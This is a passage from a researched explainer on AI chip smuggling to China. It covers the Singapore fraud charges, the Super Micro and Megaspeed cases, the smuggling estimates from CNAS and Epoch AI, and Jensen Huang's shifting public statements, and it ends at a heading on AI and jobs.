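Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains. But it can prosecute people who lie to their suppliers, so the charges are for fraud, not smuggling.

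Prosecutors charged three men, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming, on 27 February 2025, and a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July 2026 they brought further charges against all four and charged companies for the first time. The details are in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

Wei, Woon and Lim were senior figures in three companies known as the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the police allege, they told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The police also accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house.

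On 13 November 2026 a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges of acquiring the proceeds of crime. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International. If each server held eight GPUs, as AI servers often do, the servers would contain more than 7,300 chips. The charges are also relevant to the alleged lie to the suppliers, because a company that passes on 917 servers is not the end user of those servers.

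The accused had not entered pleas by early July 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, and in mid-November the authorities still spoke of charges, not convictions. The authorities have not said publicly where the servers ended up, and the police statement of July 2026 mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. In a wider investigation that includes the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, the police have been trying to find out whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country. In November 2026 the ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests to the American authorities for help with the company had produced little.

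Anthropic also cited a January 2025 article in The Information, a technology news site, for the claim that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

### What each company claimed

The argument ran together three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Did Anthropic make it? | Did its evidence support it? | Did Nvidia deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People smuggled computer parts in a fake belly and with lobsters | Yes | Yes, from customs seizures | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "tall tales" |
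| People smuggled AI chips in these ways | It implied this | No | Yes |
| Smugglers moved AI chips to China on a large scale | Yes | Partly, from the Singapore allegations and The Information's reporting | No |

Anthropic described the goods accurately, since the woman had processors and the car had GPUs. But it also wrote that the smugglers were trying to get around export controls, and nothing known about either seizure supports that. Most readers of a document about AI chips would also assume that the smuggled goods were AI chips. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, for example, reported that Anthropic had written about "AI chips" in baby bumps. "Documented" was also too strong a word for the larger cases, because the Singapore charges were only two months old and the South Korean chips were almost certainly not AI chips.

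Nvidia was wrong to call the stories tall tales. As TechSpot pointed out at the time, customs officers had photographs of both hauls, and one of them consisted of Nvidia's own cards. Nvidia's literal claim was only that nobody smuggles "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways. That description fits a complete AI server, which can weigh more than 100 kilograms. But Nvidia also sold the H100 as a plug-in card weighing little more than a kilogram, and dozens of those would fit in the boot of a car. AI chips could therefore have been smuggled with lobsters, but Anthropic had no evidence that any were.

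The small cases were poor examples for reasons beyond the type of chip. Even if the car had held 70 H100s, smugglers would have needed about 240 such trips to move $390 million worth. Border seizures are also a skewed sample, because customs officers can catch a woman hiding chips under her clothes more easily than a company with plausible paperwork.

The anecdotes did not support Anthropic's policy request either. A lower limit on purchases without a licence would not have stopped anyone smuggling chips out of Hong Kong by car. The Singapore case fitted the request much better. Singapore was in Tier 2, so under the Diffusion Rule anyone buying $390 million of AI servers there would have needed either a licence or about ten companies to split the order between. Anthropic cited this case in its submission but not in its blog post, which mentioned only the baby bump and lobster stories.

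The anecdotes were easy to mock, and mocking them let Nvidia avoid the claim about large shipments. Servers are too big and heavy to hide easily under a dress, but they can readily be sent as freight. In Singapore, the alleged deception was about who would use the servers, so nobody had to hide them. If anything, the equipment's bulk helps explain why a serious smuggler would rely on shell companies and false statements, as Anthropic said smugglers did. To answer Anthropic, Nvidia needed to show that the Singapore servers went to lawful users or that The Information's reporting was wrong, but its statement did not try to show either.

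## How many AI chips have been smuggled to China?

Nobody knows exactly, but the total is probably in the hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because researchers mostly work from discovered schemes and can only guess how many went unnoticed.

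These figures cover chips that physically entered China. They leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally allowed during this period.

### The documented cases

American prosecutors have brought several large cases since Anthropic and Nvidia first argued about smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips allegedly worth billions of dollars.

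Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, was among the first to produce guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

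Prosecutors also charged two men named Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs in American warehouses with labels bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. When the Department of Justice updated its announcement on 28 January 2026, Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing, and Yuan and Gong were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

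The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it doesn't measure how much reached China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case, the number that arrived according to its reading of the plea deal. At the price Anthropic used, $23,500 a chip, $160 million would have bought about 6,800 H100s. The actual number of chips was lower because some were H200s, which cost more, but most of the $160 million may still be for chips that never arrived or that nobody has traced.

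The Super Micro case is much larger. In early 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out how the scheme allegedly worked:

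1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers to its site in Taiwan, often after assembling them in the United States, and then delivered them to Company-1.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, including at least $510 million worth from late April to mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm figure. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as tall tales during those same weeks.

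The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, for Super Micro's auditors to inspect in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. Inspectors who only counted servers could have concluded that thousands of missing ones were still in the warehouse.

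Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has been moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea leaves little reason to doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

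The evidence about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own checks of data centres found Megaspeed equipment with the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion, but some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody checked. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but this does not show where the chips are.

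Three governments are looking into the company:

- **United States:** The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Its agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, the month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges were public on 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.
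- **Singapore:** The authorities have been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases since February 2025, as Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.
- **Malaysia:** The trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether any chips had left the country, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

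### CNAS's estimate for 2024

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed public estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published it in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* in June 2025, six weeks after the "tall tales" exchange.

Six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 a chip, about twice the normal price. Sellers described using shell companies abroad and labelling shipments as tea or toys.

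CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

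Grunewald and Fist estimated a total from this evidence using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show the range of possible totals. They simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers, and send part of the purchase to China. Prosecutors later described something like the second route in the Super Micro case, though it is unclear whether Company-1 ran a real cloud business.

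CNAS says the true number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI gives the simulation's 90 percent interval as roughly 20,000 to 800,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been as low as 1 percent or as high as 40 percent. The estimate was good evidence that smuggling went beyond a few people carrying chips in their luggage, but it was too imprecise to show whether smuggling weakened the controls slightly or seriously.

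### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

By April 2026 Epoch AI had much more evidence, including the Super Micro indictment. It estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, using data on chips leaving lawful supply chains (the diversion method) and on chips for sale in China (the resale method). Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two methods should give similar estimates.

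For the diversion method, Epoch listed the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed.

| Case | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 |
| The Singapore fraud case (Aperia and Li Ming) | 15,600 |
| All others, including Hao Global | About 14,000 |
| Total | About 282,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 percent of the total. Both counts are larger in H100-equivalents than in chips (about 80,000 and 50,000) because many of the chips were the faster B200s. The $390 million Singapore case that Anthropic cited in April 2025 now makes up less than 6 percent of the smuggling that investigators and journalists have alleged.

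Epoch then guessed what share of smuggling had been detected, with a median of 25 percent and a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote puts the top at 60 percent. Lacking direct measurements, it drew on tax evasion, where about a quarter of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about a third do. It thought chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments.

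The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. If investigators and journalists had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the 282,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000. If they had found 25 percent, the total would be about 1.1 million, and if they had found 10 percent, it would be about 2.8 million.

These totals are too high because they include every alleged chip, whether or not the allegation is true and the chip arrived. Epoch discounts them by assuming that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall, and it also adjusts for doubt about each case. For Super Micro, it counts $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers as having gone to China, and for Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none did.

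A rough version of this calculation includes three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others, for a total of 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that total by 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reports gives 153,000.

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the rough discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
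| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch's simulation, which also accounts for uncertainty about the smaller cases, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The rough calculation gives similar values for all three numbers. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

Dividing by a detection rate also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. At a 25 percent rate, three chips go undetected for every one found. Because two cases account for so much of the known total, the undetected chips would have to come from several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones. Schemes worth billions involve more people and paperwork, so investigators have probably found a larger share of them than of the small ones. In that case, multiplying the two biggest cases by four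 overstates the total.

The resale method avoids this problem because it does not start from known schemes. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per typical seller.

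If 75 dealers each handled an average of 1,600 chips that year, they would have sold 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling. That would bring the total for the year to about 146,000 chips.

In its 2025 estimate, Epoch allowed for higher sales per dealer between April and July, when the H20 needed a licence. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips into China in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single dealer called Gate of the Era. The number of dealers in 2025 is much less certain because fewer journalists counted them.

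The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weak point is the average sale per dealer, because a few very large dealers whose books nobody has seen could account for most of the trade.

### How far to trust 660,000

Epoch combined the methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion, and got a median of 660,000. This is close to the higher of the two medians, even though the lower one had more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging pulls the combined median towards that tail.

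Averaging also narrowed the range, perhaps too much. The combined interval starts at 290,000, although the diversion method alone allows for 180,000 and the resale method for 230,000. Narrowing is reasonable when two estimates have unrelated errors, but these two share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch notes that the chips the Financial Times saw on sale may include some from the Super Micro scheme. A total of 200,000 or 250,000 is therefore more plausible than the published interval suggests.

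Epoch also compared its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
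| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more on which kinds of chips were smuggled than on how many. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older A100s, while Epoch assumed about a sixth. For 2025, Epoch assumed that about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. Both the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times reporting support a large Blackwell share. The estimates' general agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's resale method.

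If Epoch's median estimate is right, China had about as much smuggled compute as xAI, a leading American lab, had in total at the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world total. China had also acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of its compute at the low end of Epoch's range, a third at the median and well over half at the high end.

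The median estimate, if correct, would also count against Amodei's view that $10 billion worth of smuggling would be hard to hide. The largest cases on Epoch's list work out at $25,000 to $34,000 a chip, so 466,000 chips would have cost between $12 billion and $16 billion. Investigators eventually noticed the biggest schemes, but many of the servers had allegedly gone by then. The median is still below the "millions of chips" that Amodei said would make the controls a failure.

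### Malaysian trade data

Epoch AI's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records, so its evidence does not depend on prosecutors, journalists or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

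Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well, because the exporter has to hide what is in the boxes, while the importer in China has much less reason to lie about it. At the prices in Epoch's largest cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 95,000 to 130,000 chips.

Two later seizures show how servers could go uncounted in Malaysia's export figures. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth RM52.9 million and declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure, in October, of servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for destinations elsewhere in Asia that the authorities did not name.

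Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Malaysia might record a server as an export to Hong Kong while China records the same server as an import from Malaysia. The two customs services may also classify equipment differently, and not every server contains AI chips. The $3.2 billion also can't be added to Epoch's figure of 660,000, because some of the same chips are probably involved in the Super Micro or Megaspeed allegations. The gap is best treated as a separate sign that the smuggling trade runs to billions of dollars.

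Searches of public records for individual shipments have found far less smuggling. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed any that smugglers declared as something else. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. The purchases are too few to affect any estimate of the total, but they show that some restricted chips reached the kind of buyer the controls were meant to stop.

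### What would narrow the range?

Finding Megaspeed's missing chips would be the quickest way to narrow the estimate. In the rough calculation above, with a detection rate of 25 percent, the total is about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none of those chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did. Investigators would need to check the serial numbers and switch the machines on, given what allegedly happened in Company-1's warehouse. Liaw's trial could also narrow the estimate for Super Micro if prosecutors produce shipping records for the whole $2.5 billion.

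Neither would show how much smuggling remains undiscovered, but investigators could estimate this directly from serial numbers. If they recorded the numbers on 1,000 smuggled servers in China and traced 250 of them to schemes they already knew about, the detection rate would be around 25 percent. This assumes that the servers are a representative sample and that their labels are genuine.

Better records of who owns each chip would also help. CNAS proposed that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. On 16 November 2026 the bureau began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Licence applications should show where new chips are supposed to go, but they will not cover chips already exported.

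Malaysia could collect more information about AI chips. It does not require a licence to import them, and its data centres do not have to disclose their customers, Teoh reports. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Comparing those permits with Chinese import records, shipment by shipment, would show how much of the trade gap comes from smuggling and how much from differences in record-keeping.

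Epoch's estimate does not cover 2026, so it is not a current total. Prosecutors have broken up some large smuggling schemes, and the US government has allowed some legal sales that might reduce demand for smuggled chips, but Epoch could not say whether smuggling had fallen. Some chips may also have since left China. WireScreen found Chinese companies claiming to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

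CNAS's most ambitious proposal was for chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The government could then make regular checks a condition of importing more chips. Investigators would have a list of unaccounted-for chips and their last known owners, which no government has today, though some of those chips might be broken or switched off rather than smuggled.

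## How did Nvidia's account of smuggling change?

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators under oath that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He still maintains that Nvidia obeyed the export controls and could not see where its chips went after other companies bought them.

Nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the law. But Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into one of Nvidia's customers, which makes what he said in May 2025 hard to defend.

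### What Huang said in 2025

Huang made the remark less than three weeks after the "tall tales" exchange, while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell chips to China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told reporters, as quoted in Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). He added that a Grace Blackwell system, a cabinet-sized computer that can hold 72 Blackwell chips, weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a pocket or a backpack. In other remarks that year, he said Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they wanted to keep buying from it.

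The argument about weight only rules out smugglers who carry the equipment themselves. Two tons divided among 72 chips is about 25 kilograms a chip. The servers in the largest alleged smuggling cases were worth at least $25,000 a chip, or roughly $1,000 a kilogram at that weight, while air freight costs a few dollars a kilogram. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (December 2026) mentioned reports that a server with 72 restricted Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

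*Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, a request for a congressional hearing, argues that if equipment this heavy is hard to move unnoticed, Congress should ask what Nvidia knew about the smuggling and when.

Self-monitoring works only if customers expect to be caught when they cheat and care about future orders. An established cloud company might meet both conditions, but a shell company set up for one purchase has no reason to care about future orders. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly passed servers on to China in both 2024 and 2025.

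Evidence of diversion already existed when Huang spoke. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found dozens of Chinese dealers offering the chips, and in February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud.

In March 2026, days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks criticised the remarks in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. They wrote that Huang's statements "were not simply wrong in hindsight", since reporting at the time had contradicted them. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang had misled the officials who decided on Nvidia's licences. They also wanted him to consider suspending licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI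 chip export licenses to China*.

The senators gave three examples, of which the Singapore investigation directly contradicted Huang. The other two were weaker. Malaysia's GPU imports had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year, but new data centres there could also explain the increase. Chinese engineers had brought data to Malaysia on hard drives, presumably to use chips there. That is a way around the controls, often a legal one, but it doesn't show that chips were reaching China.

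### What did Nvidia know about Megaspeed?

Huang told the Senate committee in December 2026 that he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression, Huang said, that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

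By this account, Nvidia kept treating Megaspeed as an acceptable customer for at least five months after Huang heard about the investigation. It cut Megaspeed off within weeks of his saying there was no evidence of diversion. But he did not say publicly that Nvidia had concerns about Megaspeed until the hearing, about a year and a half later, according to NPR.

An investigation does not prove diversion, and Huang may have expected this one to find nothing. But in May 2025 he spoke as if there were nothing to investigate, when he could have said that Nvidia had found no diversion itself and that the government was looking into the matter. Nvidia also had its own grounds for suspicion if the inspectors had met resistance at Megaspeed by then. The public accounts of the testimony do not give the date of those inspections.

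### The reversal in December 2026

In June 2026 Jensen Huang declined an invitation to a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). Pressure on him grew in November, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he did not believe she was a Chinese asset and that he had never given her confidential information.

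Huang first acknowledged the smuggling in private on 1 December, when members of two House committees questioned him for more than 11 hours. He began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Later that day he accepted that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled there, TechSpot reports, without saying whether Megaspeed was involved. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said Huang had dropped his long-standing argument that smuggling was "fake news".

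Two days later he repeated the admission in public: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also defended Nvidia, saying that as far as he knew, it had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed at the time was sending chips to China or planning to. This could be true even if several customers were diverting chips and Nvidia suspected them, so long as it did not believe they were.

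Warren accused Huang of lying when he said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Bell (2026), in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, also quotes him as saying, "I made statements that were truthful." But in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of *any* diversion. Even if Megaspeed turns out to be innocent, that would not explain the Singapore prosecutions or the Chinese dealers.

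It is harder to establish that Huang lied than that he was wrong, because lying depends on what he knew and believed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave the House members a separate interview on 2 December. *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) reports that a committee summary found the two men appeared to contradict each other on several issues. The committee had not released full transcripts by the Senate hearing, so outsiders could not check how serious the apparent contradictions were.

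### What can a chip vendor see?

Huang's main explanation was the length of the supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres. He called it "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way, according to The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026).

Nvidia knows less about who has its chips each time they are resold. It knows how many chips it sold to a server maker. It may also learn who ordered the finished servers, but it relies on that buyer to say where they will go. If the buyer is a cloud company, Nvidia may have no idea who rents the computers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about such renters, Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

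This explanation fits the Super Micro case fairly well, because Nvidia was two sales away from the alleged smuggling and one of the accused co-founded Super Micro.

It fits Megaspeed less well. Epoch AI notes press reports that Megaspeed bought partly from Nvidia itself. Nvidia was also able to put the company on a "no-sell" list and inspect its data centres. Huang may be right that he is only now learning from the media about firms affiliated with Megaspeed, but Nvidia clearly knew about Megaspeed itself.

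A vendor can learn a lot from an inspection, depending on what the inspectors check, but an engineer can confirm that a server works without asking who owns it or where it will be next month. Epoch counts as smuggled 2,400 H100s that a Chinese company ordered for $120 million. According to Epoch, the order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

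Nvidia counted the GPUs at Megaspeed. Comparing that count with Megaspeed's imports revealed the gap of about 50,000 GPUs, which no sales record would have shown. But an inventory cannot show where the missing chips are, and Nvidia can only count the chips the owner lets it see.

Nvidia now says it can do better. Huang told senators about Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia developed to help verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its immediate customers. He also announced new posts for compliance and national security. This is a change from 2025, when he trusted customers to police themselves.

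But Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse the technology, and smugglers have the most reason to refuse. If many honest customers also refuse it, Nvidia will learn very little when a chip does not report its location. The system would work better if Nvidia or the government required buyers to accept it as a condition of sale.

### Which of Nvidia's denials survive?

Nvidia and Huang have denied several different things, and the admission in December 2026 settled only some of them.

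| Date | Statement | What it denied | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | Stories of large, heavy electronics in fake bellies or with lobsters are "tall tales" | Particular methods of smuggling | Only for complete AI servers; the seizures of smaller computer parts were real |
| May 2025 | There is no evidence of any diversion | That smuggling occurs | No, Huang has reversed it |
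| May 2025 | A two-ton system will not fit in a backpack | By implication, that smuggling could be large | No, smugglers can use freight |
| 2025 | Customers monitor themselves | By implication, that Nvidia needed to watch them | No, Nvidia has introduced its own tracking |
| December 2026 | Megaspeed did not divert chips, as far as Huang knows | One customer's guilt | Unresolved |
| December 2026 | China's military is unlikely to depend on American technology | That access to the chips would matter much to the military | Unresolved |
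| December 2026 | Nvidia complied with the export controls | Legal responsibility | Yes, so far |

Huang's admission does not indicate the scale of the smuggling. It would be true whether smugglers had moved a few hundred computers or most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates. Nvidia is better placed than outside researchers to narrow the range, because it can compare its sales records with its inspections and, increasingly, with location data from its chips. It could publish an estimate without naming any customers.

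When Warren asked whether Nvidia had described the risks accurately in its licence applications, Huang said the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That may be right, since an army has good reason to avoid equipment whose supply an adversary can cut off. But a military can use chips without depending on them. C4ADS found small purchases of chips by Chinese institutions with defence ties, which show some demand but not how the institutions used the chips.

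Commercial buyers clearly find smuggled chips useful, since they would hardly pay large markups for machines they could not run. Epoch notes that the chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case on its list, servers worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million.

Nvidia's best-supported claim is that it obeyed the law. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Three days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said on television that the department had no evidence of a crime by either, and that Nvidia had helped with its export investigations (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He also said that brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not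 crimes*, 2026). If so, Nvidia may have been among the companies they deceived.

President Trump overstated this conclusion when he claimed, as Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November, that Huang had been exonerated. The Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang by then, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Determined Jensen Huang Is Not a Threat* (2026). Blanche had based his conclusion on the investigations into Super Micro and Megaspeed. Those investigations could well have found messages from an Nvidia employee helping smugglers, so the lack of evidence is some reason to think that no employee did. They were less likely to establish whether Nvidia's managers had ignored warnings, which could be a serious failure without being a crime. Blanche also said that the department would charge anyone at Nvidia it found to have committed a crime,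 according to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026).

The Commerce Department may hold the best evidence of what Nvidia knew. A Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to the company, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). If officials gave Nvidia specific evidence against Megaspeed before May 2025, Huang could no longer plausibly say his remark was truthful. If they sent only general warnings, or nothing until June, he could more easily argue that he had been careless rather than dishonest. Lutnick, whose department would have sent the letters, is due to appear before the Senate committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

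## Who has been closer to right about AI and jobs?

So far Huang has been closer to right about employment as a whole, and Amodei about young people starting out in office jobs. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The US rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). But young Americans have been losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, and the gap is still widening. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so he could still be right about overall unemployment.

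### The forecast and the reply

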